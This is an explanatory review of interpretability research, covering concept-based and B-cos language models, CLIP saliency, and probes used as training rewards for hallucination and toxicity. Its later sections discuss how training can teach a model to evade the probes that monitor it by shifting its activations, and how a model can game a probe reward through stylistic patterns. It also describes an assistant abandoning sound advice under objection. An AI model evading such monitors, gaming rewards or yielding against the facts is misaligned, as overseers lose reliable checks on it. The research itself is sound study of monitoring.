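Kenny and Shah started with BERT, an older Google model that classifies text rather than writing it, already trained on the liability task. They kept its weights fixed and trained a new decision stage on top. In the main version, BERT reads each sentence separately and produces an embedding z, a list of activations that summarises the sentence. For each concept, the new stage averages the embeddings of the marked examples into a prototype p. It then scores every sentence by its distance from p:

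s = log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

The constant ε prevents division by zero. The score falls from about 2.40 at a squared distance of 0.1 to about 0.11 at a squared distance of 9. The model keeps the highest score for each concept and multiplies the eight scores by a small table of weights. An expert first set each weight to +1 or −1, and training could then change its size but not its sign.

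Suppose the highest score is 2.40 for "insured driver is liable" and 0.11 for "insured driver is not liable". With only these two concepts and the starting weights, the "liable" class gets 2.40 − 0.11 = 2.29 and the "not liable" class gets −2.29. Anyone can look up which sentence produced each number.

Kenny and Shah compared this with versions that learned their own prototypes, without human concepts or fixed signs, and with versions in which each sentence's embedding also included context from the rest of the text. They repeated the tests on beer reviews. The "concept" columns show how often the model ranked the right concept first for a marked sentence.

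| Model | Insurance accuracy (%) | Insurance concept (%) | Beer accuracy (%) | Beer concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.7 | – | 84.2 | – |
| Separate sentences, learned prototypes | 63.3 | 7.3 | 80.1 | 8.8 |
| Separate sentences, human concepts | 60.8 | 45.9 | 77.4 | 44.3 |
| Context (averaged), learned prototypes | 69.0 | 12.3 | 83.7 | 15.1 |
| Context (averaged), human concepts | 66.3 | 19.8 | 81.4 | 18.8 |
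| Context (attention), human concepts | 64.5 | 17.3 | 85.1 | 20.4 |

Kenny and Shah's main result is that the model with separate sentences and human concepts scores 7.3 points lower on average than ordinary BERT, a drop they call the regulation performance trade-off. But the human concepts and fixed signs account for only about 2.6 points of it. The other 4.7 points come from the rest of the design. Most of that loss seems to occur because the model reads each sentence alone, and a sentence such as "She did not stop" means much less without the one before it.

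With context, the human concepts reduced performance much less, and one version beat BERT on the beer reviews, scoring 85.1%. (Kenny and Shah attribute this score to a model without human concepts in their text, but list it with the human-concept models in their results table.) However, these versions ranked the right concept first only about a fifth of the time. Their explanations are also less informative, because a sentence's embedding can now contain information from anywhere in the account, so the highlighted sentence may not be the one that mattered.

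The eight scores fully determine the class, so the last step of the explanation is exact. It is much less certain that each score measures what its name suggests. The best model ranked the right concept first less than half the time. Some of this is noise in the labels, since the two firms marked overlapping passages for a concept only 61.2% of the time. BERT's embeddings may also still encode a driver's gender, and the design does not stop gender from moving a sentence closer to the "liable" prototype. An auditor could test for this by changing "he" to "she" and checking whether the scores change. Some concepts are also very broad, such as "Insured driver is liable", which points to a sentence but barely explains a verdict of liable.

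An insurer cares more about how well its adjusters decide with the model's help than about the model's accuracy alone. Kenny and Shah asked eight adjusters to classify eight accounts each, four with the model's help and four without. For the assisted accounts, adjusters saw the model's prediction and the sentence that contributed most to it. They took an average of 110 seconds with help and 123 seconds without, and rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 with help and 6.4 without. The eight adjusters made one mistake in total.

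This is weak evidence of a benefit. The two average times have standard errors of about 15 and 30 seconds, so the 13-second difference could easily be due to chance. The study's statistically significant result compares the five adjusters who were faster with help to the three who were slower, and groups chosen by their outcomes will almost always differ on those outcomes. There was only one mistake in 64 decisions, so the model had almost no room to improve accuracy, and the test left out cases of partial liability, which are probably the hardest.

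The study also had no adjusters working with ordinary BERT, so it can't show whether the explanations made up for the lower accuracy. Kenny and Shah acknowledge that the prediction alone may have helped. To find out, a hospital would need to give some nurses the more accurate model without explanations and others the less accurate model with them, then compare their decisions.

### Rewriting a language model as a linear map

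The insurance model adds a readable stage to an opaque one. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, instead change every layer, so that the calculation behind an output also shows how much each word contributed. Their starting point is that, for any one input x, an ordinary network behaves roughly like a linear function:

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

Both W and b depend on the input. Researchers can divide W(x)x among the words, but b(x) doesn't belong to any word, so part of the output stays unexplained. W(x) also often gives weight to irrelevant words.

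To convert a pretrained model, Wang and colleagues delete all the bias terms, which are constants that layers add to their results. They also delete the activation function in the final classification stage. They then replace each linear layer, which would compute wᵀx + b, with a B-cos layer:

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is w scaled to length 1, and B is a setting slightly above 1. The cosine measures how closely x and ŵ point the same way, so the layer responds weakly to inputs that match its weights poorly. For example, if x = (3, 4) and B = 1.5, weights of (0.6, 0.8) point the same way as x and give 5, as they would in an ordinary layer. Weights of (1, 0) would normally give 3, but their cosine with x is 0.6, so the B-cos layer gives 3 × √0.6, or about 2.3. To get strong responses, training has to align the weights with patterns that matter for the task.

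For a given input, the cosine is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Attention and the remaining activation functions work the same way once the input is given. Multiplying all the matrices together produces a single linear map with nothing left over:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x = W(x)x

Each word's contribution is its part of this product, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. Suppose a hospital's classifier gives a message a score of 3.0 for "urgent". The explanation might assign 2.4 to "passed", 0.4 to "out" and 0.2 to everything else. The hospital could then see that the model might also give a high score to "I passed my exam".

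The new layers keep the pretrained weights, but the changes disrupt the model, so it needs more training to recover. Wang and colleagues combine this training with fine-tuning on the task. Compared with an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT, accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell from 94.1% to 91.0%, which means about 50% more mistakes. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic. On HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, they also give the drop as about 1 point in their text, but their detailed results show a fall from 80.8% to 78.6%.

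More training can recover some of this, but it takes more computing power. In one run, Wang and colleagues converted BERT and trained it on general text for 20 passes before fine-tuning it. Accuracy on the film reviews rose to 92.9%, and the explanations scored better too. The run took about 37,000 training steps, compared with 4,300 for the standard method.

Wang and colleagues used several tests to check whether the explanations were faithful. In one, they masked the words that an explanation ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell. If those words caused the prediction, confidence should fall a long way. In another, they joined texts from different classes and measured how much of the credit for each class went to the text from that class. Guessing would give 50%. The table compares B-cos with the best of six standard explanation methods applied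 to ordinary BERT.

| Dataset | Masking, best standard method | Masking, B-cos | Joined texts, best standard method (%) | Joined texts, B-cos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.2 | 64.2 | 84.5 | 87.9 |
| IMDB | 58.3 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| HateXplain | 44.9 | 59.7 | 67.2 | 77.6 |

B-cos did better in five of the six comparisons. But the masking scores come from different models, and a model that relies on fewer words will lose more confidence when those words are masked, however good the explanation is. A comparison within one model is more convincing. On HateXplain, the B-cos model's own explanation scored 59.7 on the masking test, while a standard gradient-based explanation of the same model scored 44.9. B-cos had less of an advantage on this test over Saloss, which trains ordinary BERT with an added term for faithfulness. The best explanation of the Saloss model scored 58.7 on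 HateXplain, though the model was less accurate than B-cos.

Even when word contributions add up exactly to a model's score, the way credit is split between the words can be arbitrary. Suppose the score is x₁x₂, where x₁ stands for "not" and x₂ for "good". One can treat x₂ as the weight and give all the credit to "not", or treat x₁ as the weight and give it all to "good". Either way, the contributions sum to the score. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in practice: the total for a phrase like "not good" made sense, but the contribution of "good" alone was positive in some examples and negative in others. They recommend the method for tasks such as detecting sentiment or toxicity, where particular words provide the evidence, and consider it less useful for multi-step reasoning.

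Five annotators rated B-cos explanations for 100 examples significantly higher than those from three standard methods, both for how easy they were to understand and for how well they matched the annotators' own reasoning. Neither rating measures faithfulness. The examples also included only cases where the ordinary and B-cos models made the same prediction, so the ratings don't reflect most of the effect of the B-cos model's extra errors.

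The converted model also flagged posts containing the word "black" as toxic more often than ordinary BERT did, a bias that average accuracy doesn't show. Of the HateXplain test posts containing the word, about 49% were labeled toxic and ordinary BERT flagged 53%. The converted model flagged 60% with B = 1, 57% with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues argue that faithful explanations make this kind of bias easier to spot and correct, which is plausible, but they leave the correction to future work.

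Wang and colleagues made a first attempt at converting two text-generating models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. With B = 1.1 and further training, reported perplexity improved slightly for GPT-2 (from 3.10 to 3.04) but worsened for Llama (from 2.51 to 2.64). These figures are so low that they are probably logarithms, in which case Llama's perplexity rose by about 14%. The explanations identified the relevant earlier words better than most standard methods did, but the models are small and the tests covered only grammar and simple references to people.

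### Clearer maps from image models

CLIP is a widely used OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Researchers often explain it with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect its output, but the maps for CLIP tend to look like noise. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, trained its image encoder to resist tiny changes to the pixels. Leaving out two smoothing terms, training solves

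min over θ of max over δ of ½‖f_θ(x + δ) − f_original(x)‖², with every |δ_i| ≤ ε

Adversarial fine-tuning finds the small change to an image that moves its embedding furthest from the original model's, then adjusts the weights to keep the two embeddings close. If each pixel can change by at most ε, and g is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, the change can move the output by at most ε Σ|g_i|. Training therefore pushes most of the g_i towards zero. The simplest saliency map plots g, so it becomes sparser and cleaner.

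With the simplest explanation map, the brightest point fell on the object named in the caption 26% of the time before fine-tuning and 71% afterwards. With Grad-ECLIP, an explanation method designed for CLIP, the rate rose only from 86.6% to 87.4%. The original model evidently already used the object in most cases, so much of the gain on the simplest map seems to come from making the model easier to explain with a crude method.

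The cost depends on how large a pixel change the model has to resist. Gong and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet, whose photographs they used for the fine-tuning, and on 13 datasets that they did not use:

| Largest pixel change (out of 255) | ImageNet (%) | Average of 13 other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 75.9 | 70.1 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 67.1 |
| 4 | 70.9 | 61.0 |

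The saliency results above come from training with a change of 4, so the corresponding drop in accuracy is the 12 points in the last row, although the accuracy tests used a larger version of CLIP. The training also made CLIP more resistant to attack. When Gong and colleagues attacked the models with pixel changes of up to 2, the original CLIP got almost every image wrong, while the version in the last row averaged 46% accuracy on the 13 other datasets.

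A similar trade-off can arise in models that generate images. Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-offs in Fine-tuned Diffusion Models Between Accuracy and Interpretability*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. In one version they trained the text encoder, which reads the report, along with the rest of the model, and in the other they froze it. They then looked at where in an X-ray the model attended when it processed the name of a disease, and compared this with bounding boxes that radiologists had checked.

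The version with the trained encoder made more realistic images. Its FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, was 61.9, compared with 75.5 for the frozen version (lower is better). But its attention located diseases hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 54%, compared with 79% for the frozen version. The result looks less like a trade-off when performance is measured by how well an existing classifier detects the requested disease in the generated images. The two versions scored almost the same on average (77.3% and 77.1%), and the frozen one did better on six of eight diseases.

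### Why the price differs

A tighter constraint usually reduces performance more. The insurance model had to reduce an account of an accident to eight numbers, while a B-cos model keeps every word and all its layers and loses only some flexibility in how those layers respond. Developers can also adjust the constraint within one method. B-cos accuracy on HateXplain peaked at a B of about 1.25 and declined at higher values, and CLIP got steadily worse on the other datasets as it had to resist larger changes.

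But a constraint does little harm to performance if it removes something the task doesn't need. With the mildest CLIP training, average accuracy on the 13 other datasets fell by 2.8 points, and 84% of that loss came from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where accuracy fell from 63% to 32%. The average for the other 12 fell by half a point. Recognising land use from satellite images may depend on faint textures that CLIP learned to ignore, though Gong and colleagues didn't test this.

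The diffusion models are more direct evidence of the same thing. Stable Diffusion learned from ordinary captions, and its text encoder splits a medical word such as "cardiomegaly" into four pieces, so freezing the encoder on X-rays prevents learning that would help. Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the comparison with everyday photographs and captions, which the encoder already handled well. There the frozen version did better on both measures, with an FID of 19.4 compared with 25.0 and an AUROC of 91.5% compared with 90.1%. The hospital could expect a similar pattern. If its doctors can list everything that makes a message urgent, forcing the model to use their list may barely reduce its performance. But if experienced nurses respond to things they can't put into words, the model will lose that information.

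The size of the trade-off also depends on how researchers score interpretability. Most scores measure whether an explanation matches what a person would point to, using radiologists' boxes, marked passages, the position of an object or annotators' ratings. In an example from Rudin, an image model's saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlighted nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog. Either map could pass a test of whether it highlights the dog, but neither explains why the model chose one label over the other.

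A low score can also mislead. In the X-ray model with the trained text encoder, the names of diseases no longer pointed to the right place, but the end-of-text marker still did, almost as well as in the frozen version. Much of the location information had moved to a token that the test didn't cover, just as a frozen probe can miss information that a fresh probe would find.

Work on weight-sparse transformers gives stronger reason for caution about explanations that are easy to read. Training sets most of these models' weights to zero, in the hope that each task will depend on a small circuit that people can follow. Researchers find the circuit by pruning as many components as they can while the rest still does the task. A replication confirmed that these circuits are usually smaller than those in ordinary models and that people can make sense of them, but it also found that they can misrepresent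 the model.

In one test, pruning was used to find a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It produced a circuit with only about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason to expect the original model to do this task. A circuit for a sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 components. So pruning can build a new mechanism out of a model's parts instead of uncovering the one the model uses.

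Another test used sentences with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. In every example used for pruning, one person was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and picking the opposite gender. Many of the pruned circuits seem to have done this, because they failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been using something else. Someone who relied on one of these circuits to predict the model's answers in those cases would have been wrong, even if they understood the circuit perfectly.

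These failures come from the pruning, not from sparse training itself, but they show that a circuit can be small enough to read and highly accurate without being faithful. The masking tests for B-cos come closer to measuring faithfulness because they change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies.

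## Rewarding a model with a probe that detects hallucinations

Developers can also use probes to choose which outputs to reward in training. This could help with tasks such as getting obscure facts right, where checking every answer is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train a chat model to repair its own hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They report 58% fewer hallucinations, but the same monitoring reduces them by about 31% without this training. They also tested their probes on the trained model, which few studies of this kind do. The probes still seem to work fairly well, though one of the tests was not very sensitive.

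### Four probes and three choices

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, call their method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). They applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chat model from Google.

They started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemma answered each question four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, then picked out every checkable claim and looked it up on the web. Answers contained about 65 claims on average. Of the 5 million claims, Gemini found support for 65%, marked 23% as unsupported and could not settle the other 12%. Only the unsupported claims count as hallucinations.

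Prasad and colleagues then fitted four probes to Gemma's activations so that they would not have to query Gemini every time. The first finds where each claim begins and ends. The second estimates the probability that the claim is false, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. If the probability is at least 0.7, the system shows Gemma the claim in a separate context and asks it to maintain, retract or correct it. A retraction only has to withdraw the claim, while a correction must also give the right information. The last two probes score these repairs, one for corrections and the other for retractions. They learned from about 660,000 repairs that Gemini had graded.

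Suppose the hospital's assistant writes that most fainting comes from low iron, and the monitor flags the claim. The assistant might add "actually, let me check that" and explain that the usual cause is a brief drop in blood pressure. The correction probe then reads the activations on this new text and might score it 0.8.

Before training, Gemma was bad at corrections. Only 15% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions. If both earned the same reward, training would probably teach the model to retract everything. The rewards are therefore roughly

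correction: p_c

retraction: 0.65 × (p_r − λ)

where p_c and p_r are the probes' scores. The value of λ rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the repairs and falls when they make up less. If p_r is 0.9 and λ is 0.1, the retraction earns 0.52, so a correction with a score of 0.6 would earn more.

The original Gemma also checks whether each repair is readable and specific. A repair that fails these checks receives no reward or a small penalty. Maintaining a claim also receives no reward, even if the claim is true.

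### Why the reward comes from a frozen model

The model being trained writes the repair, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text, and the reward probes score the frozen copy's activations. The reward is p(h₀(y)), where y is the text of the repair, h₀(y) is the frozen copy's activations, and p is the probes' score. The weights θ that training changes do not appear in this expression, so training can raise the reward only by changing what the model writes.

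If the probe read the trained model instead, the reward would be p(h_θ(y)). Training could then raise the reward without changing the text, by shifting the activations away from what the probe detects. The risk is greatest when training backpropagates the probe's score into the model, because the gradient then directly changes the activations that the probe reads.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared the two designs. One training signal came from a frozen model and could affect the trained model only through the probabilities of its output words. The other added a term that let training change the activations directly through a probe. The original monitor kept working with the first signal but got worse with the second. Moving the monitor to a different layer did not help, because the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards,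 even though the probe in the training signal read layer 19.

The activations still changed under the frozen design. In a Mistral model, the frozen reward produced a rotation of about 50 degrees, compared with up to 62 degrees when training went through the probe. Yet the original probe still worked with the frozen reward, so a large rotation alone does not show that a monitor has failed.

A frozen reader also doesn't prevent the model from learning to write in ways that fool the probe. If good corrections in the probe's training data tend to sound confident, training may reward confidence. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on puzzles that ask for an equation using given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe identified correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.98.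 When they used the probe to choose the best of 16 solutions, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. When they used it as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 points because the model learned stylistic patterns that had been correlated with correct solutions.

Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe read the model being trained, so their result doesn't test the frozen design. But the model's style is visible in its text, and a frozen model would process the same text. They prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the answer, which isn't available for open-ended factual claims. RLFR instead relies on the readability checks, a penalty for drifting from the original model, and a fairly short training run of 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues also found that the reward probes attended mostly to names and the relations between them in a few successful repairs, and more to punctuation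 in a failed correction. This is encouraging but covers very few examples.

### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new questions and had Gemini count the false claims. The original Gemma made an average of 17.5 false claims per answer. After training, it made 15.8 without the monitor, or 10% fewer. Training had rewarded only the model's repairs, so the improvement in its original answers must have carried over from them.

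The largest drop came from inserting each repair into the answer while the model was still writing it. This cut the number of false claims from 15.8 to 9.6, a drop equal to 35% of the original 17.5. Once a repair is in the text, the model is less likely to build on the error, and it may also become more careful in general.

Finally, the monitor caught about 5.4 of the 9.6 false claims remaining per answer, and the repairs dealt properly with 3.1 of them. But the system also flagged 0.9 true claims, which the model wrongly "repaired". The net gain is 2.2 claims, or 13% of the original number, which leaves 7.4 false claims, 58% fewer than at the start.

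The untrained model can use the same monitor and insert its own repairs. The detailed results imply the following comparison, in percentage points of the original number of false claims:

| Source of the reduction | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false claims without help | 0 | 10 |
| Repairs placed in the answer | 26 | 35 |
| Claims repaired, minus true claims damaged | 5 | 13 |
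| Total | 31 | 58 |

Training therefore accounts for about 27 of the 58 points. The trained model also chose the best of 32 repairs for each claim, while the untrained model wrote only one, but this explains very little of the difference, since the trained model still reaches 57% with a single repair. If the hospital preferred to show repairs beside the answer instead of inserting them, the untrained model would reach about 6% and the trained one 31%. Training adds roughly 25 points either way, a large improvement but smaller than one might assume from the headline.

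Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to train the reward probes helped less. That model reached 39% with repairs inserted, but made no fewer false claims without them. Prasad and colleagues evaluated it with only one random seed. They also didn't repeat the reinforcement learning with a probe fitted to shuffled labels, so some of its gain could come from the checks for readability and specificity, or from practice at writing repairs.

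There is some evidence that the probes pick up information about Gemma's mistakes that is present in its activations but missing from its written grades. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 repairs for each flagged claim. Choosing among them with the probes gave a success rate of 34%, compared with 22% when choosing by Gemma's written grades and 17% for a single repair. In an earlier version of the project, using Gemma's written grades as the reward made the model hallucinate more.

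Of the false claims that the monitor caught, the trained model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. A proper retraction warns the reader but doesn't supply the missing fact, and some corrections don't supply much either. In one answer, Gemma had misattributed a finding about cancer cells to "Weinberg et al. (2010)". Its repair said that no such study existed and that the finding rested on numerous studies. Gemini graded this as a full correction, although it gave the reader no source for the finding.

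### What the probe reward saves

Each training step scores 32,768 repairs. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the reward calculations for the first 300 steps cost $3,818, based on 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors. Having Gemini grade the same repairs would take one web search for each, at $35 per thousand:

32,768 × 300 × $0.035 = $344,064

The probes are therefore about 90 times cheaper to run, but this comparison leaves out the cost of making them. At the same price per search, grading the 660,000 repairs used to train the reward probes would cost about $23,000. That would bring the total to about $27,000, still less than a tenth of the cost of using Gemini throughout, and a developer could reuse the probes in later runs. Gemini's rewards might also be more accurate and require fewer training steps, as Prasad and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the saving is probably large enough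 to determine whether most developers could afford this kind of training.

### Side effects on the model

Scores on eight of ten benchmarks changed by less than a point. The score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose by one point, and the score on MMLU fell by two, from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall, but a change in how the model formats its answers could.

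The tests could have missed a loss of maths ability, so the flat scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The original model scored 23.3% on the MATH benchmark in these tests, while Google reports 83.8% for the same model, so the tests seem to miss most of its ability. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompts and in how answers were extracted may explain the gap.

The model became more accurate without saying much less. It made 63.4 claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. Inserting repairs lowered the number to about 59, but this 7% drop is far too small to explain why false claims fell by almost half. Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time in a blind comparison of 999 pairs, so the quality of the writing apparently stayed about the same.

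Training also changed the model's next-word probabilities slightly more on false claims than on true ones. Prasad and colleagues take this as a sign that the update was well targeted, but a model is probably less certain about the facts it gets wrong, and any fine-tuning might change uncertain predictions more. The ordinarily fine-tuned model could have served as a control.

More worryingly, the trained model almost never maintained a true claim that the monitor had wrongly flagged, whereas the original Gemma did so 29 to 44% of the time. This follows directly from the reward, which gives no credit for maintaining a claim. The 58% already accounts for the damaged claims, but the hospital's assistant was already abandoning sound advice when patients objected, and RLFR would teach it to do the same whenever the monitor flagged that advice. Prasad and colleagues did not test whether the trained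 model also gives in more easily to users. The hospital could reduce the risk by including true claims in training and rewarding the assistant for maintaining them.

Inserted repairs also derailed the answer in about 3% of cases. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained model first corrected a detail about a government raid and later wrote that it had never heard of the case. For the rest of the answer, it kept describing the case and then withdrawing what it had written.

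### Whether the probes still work after training

Prasad and colleagues measured the monitor's precision and recall on the trained model. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the monitor flags. If an answer contains ten false claims and the monitor flags eight claims, six of them false, its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60.

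With repairs inserted into the answers, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. Without them, the figures were 0.88 and 0.61. On their own, these numbers can't show whether training weakened the monitor, because the earlier AUROC of 0.94 measures something else and comes from a different test. Prasad and colleagues don't state the precision and recall for the untrained model, but they do list how many false claims the monitor caught and how many true ones it flagged. From these counts one can calculate roughly comparable figures:

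| Repairs inserted? | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Untrained | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| No | Trained | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Yes | Untrained | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Yes | Trained | 0.85 | 0.56 |

Without inserted repairs, the monitor worked almost as well after training as before. Its precision fell slightly, but this may be because false claims became rarer, which makes a larger share of the alarms false even if the monitor is no weaker. Both before and after training, it flagged about 2.6% of the claims that were not false.

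With inserted repairs, the probe's recall fell by 6 points, and its false alarms fell from about 2.5% to 1.9% of the claims that were not hallucinated. The probe's scores may have dropped across the board, which a lower threshold could partly fix. The trained model may instead have stopped making the mistakes that are easiest to detect, or the probe may have become worse at telling true claims from false ones. To find out, researchers would have to run the same answers through both models, but here the probe read each model's own answers.

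The reward did not include the monitor's probes, so checking that they still worked tested for side effects of training. Training could directly teach the model to deceive the reward probes, and a model that had learned to do so should give them misleading activations. Prasad and colleagues had the reward probes choose the best of 32 repairs for each flagged claim, once using the original model's activations and once using the trained model's. The chosen repairs succeeded about 55% of the time in both cases. The paper's main text describes a test with one random seed, but the detailed results list three, with similar outcomes.

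This is the right kind of comparison because both models processed the same repairs, but it isn't very sensitive. A single repair from the trained model already succeeds 52% of the time, and using the probes to choose among 32 adds only about 3 points, so a probe that had lost most of its accuracy could still score close to 55%. The share of full corrections is a slightly more sensitive measure, since it rises from 17% to 23%. Measuring each reward probe's AUROC on both models would be a much better test.

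*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own account of the work, concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. It presents the work as an early step in a wider programme of using interpretability to guide training, though it calls the transfer result "only a first data point". Because of the frozen design, changing the representations could not have raised the reward, so the experiment can't show how hard changing them would have been.

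### How far the result carries

The experiment covers one model and 360 training steps. Prasad and colleagues say that with more optimisation the model might still learn to evade the probes. BLOCK-EM's protection faded with longer training, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

No independent group appears to have repeated RLFR as of October 2026, but related experiments have used internal signals in similar ways. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe during reinforcement learning to discourage theatrical reasoning, in which a model keeps writing as though it were still working out an answer it has already settled on. On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced less theatrical reasoning after training, and the frozen probe separated theatrical from genuine reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000 before, during and after training. This is good evidence that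 the model didn't learn to evade the probe, although the gap between the two groups could have narrowed without lowering the AUROC.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) adds a hallucination signal to the reward for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. A frozen critic estimates the risk of hallucination from attention-head activity, and a high estimate lowers the reward. The rest of the reward measures how closely the answer matches a reference answer, so the model can't earn a high reward from a low risk estimate alone.

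It can also be easy to raise an internal signal without improving performance. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, SAE features in a robot's control model were associated with the stages of a task and, in a small pilot, with its outcome. Choosing actions by these features produced a much higher internal reward than choosing at random, but the robot did not succeed more often. RLFR's probes may have done better because they were trained on graded examples of the behaviour the researchers wanted.

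The largest remaining uncertainty is the grading. Gemini labelled the data used to train the probes, then graded the final results with mostly the same instructions. If Gemini regularly labels some kind of true claim as false, the probes will learn the error, training will discourage those claims, and Gemini's grades will show an improvement. The model could also shift towards claims that Gemini can't determine to be true or false, which don't count as hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, using their own web searches, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini. Before relying on a 58% reduction, the hospital would want its own doctors to grade a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

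## Penalising toxicity with a probe and testing whether detection survives

RLFR's reward probes read a frozen copy of the model, so training could not raise the reward by changing the activations they read. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) ran two experiments, one without this protection, and tested whether they could still detect toxicity after training. They could in both experiments, but only one made the model much less toxic. The study is small, and its most surprising result may be partly noise.

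### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the measure is a probe's score, and before training a high score usually goes with a toxic answer. Training can lower the score because the model writes less abuse or because its activations have moved to where the probe doesn't respond, and the score alone can't be used to tell which has happened.

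The law also applies to classifiers that read only the text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), human raters agreed that several detoxification methods had made a model's output less toxic. But after the strongest methods, most of the texts that an automatic classifier still rated as very likely toxic were false positives, so lowering the classifier's score further might not have made the model less toxic.

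### Two ways to train with a probe

Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without the safety training that would have made toxic answers rare. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about 2 million public online comments. A RoBERTa classifier, a small language model already trained to recognise toxic text, scored each response from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of at least 0.5 as toxic.

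Wehner and Fritz averaged each response's layer-20 activations over all the tokens the model had written. They then fitted linear probes to these averages, using a separate set of 500 labelled responses for each probe. The average cosine similarity between ten of the probes was only 0.25, so they detected toxicity along quite different directions. Wehner and Fritz trained the model with either one probe or ten, and kept two more out of training.

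In the first experiment, the probe chose examples for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The response with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the response with the highest score became the rejected one. A baseline run used the RoBERTa classifier to make the same choice. The loss for each pair is

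−log σ(0.1 × [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

where Δ is how much the log probability of a response has changed since training began. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the preferred response by 5 and lowers the rejected one by 5, the loss falls to 0.31.

The second experiment trained the model to reproduce 10,000 toxic comments, as a developer might do with unfiltered text from social media that also contains useful information. The loss was

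L = L_text + λ·p(h)

where L_text measures how badly the model predicts the comment, p(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe reads from the activations, and λ was 1. The probe stayed frozen, but it read the activations of the model in training.

These designs put very different pressure on the probe. In preference training, the probe's scores determine the preferred responses before the first update, so later changes to the model's activations can't affect those preferences. In supervised training, the toxic text is fixed, so the model can lower the penalty only by representing that text in a way that the probe scores as less toxic.

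### What happened to toxicity and detection

The original model gave toxic answers to 22 or 23% of 100 test comments. After training, the results were:

| Training | Toxic answers (%) | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 | 37.2 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 37.0 |
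| Preference, 10 probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 36.9 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 34.2 |
| Supervised, 1 probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 33.9 |
| Supervised, 10 probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 | 34.0 |

Preference training with one probe cut toxic answers from 23 to 14 in 100. Training with the classifier left three fewer, but that gap is well within chance, and the classifier had an advantage because it also judged the final answers. Even the probe's reduction is only a little over one and a half standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent, and Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with a single random seed.

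Adding the probes apparently did not reduce the model's fluency. Perplexity on Wikipedia was nearly the same with and without them, and all three preference runs raised perplexity on the toxic comments from 39 to between 41 and 42. But perplexity can miss the loss of a particular skill, as the circuit experiments showed, and Wehner and Fritz did not test reasoning or knowledge.

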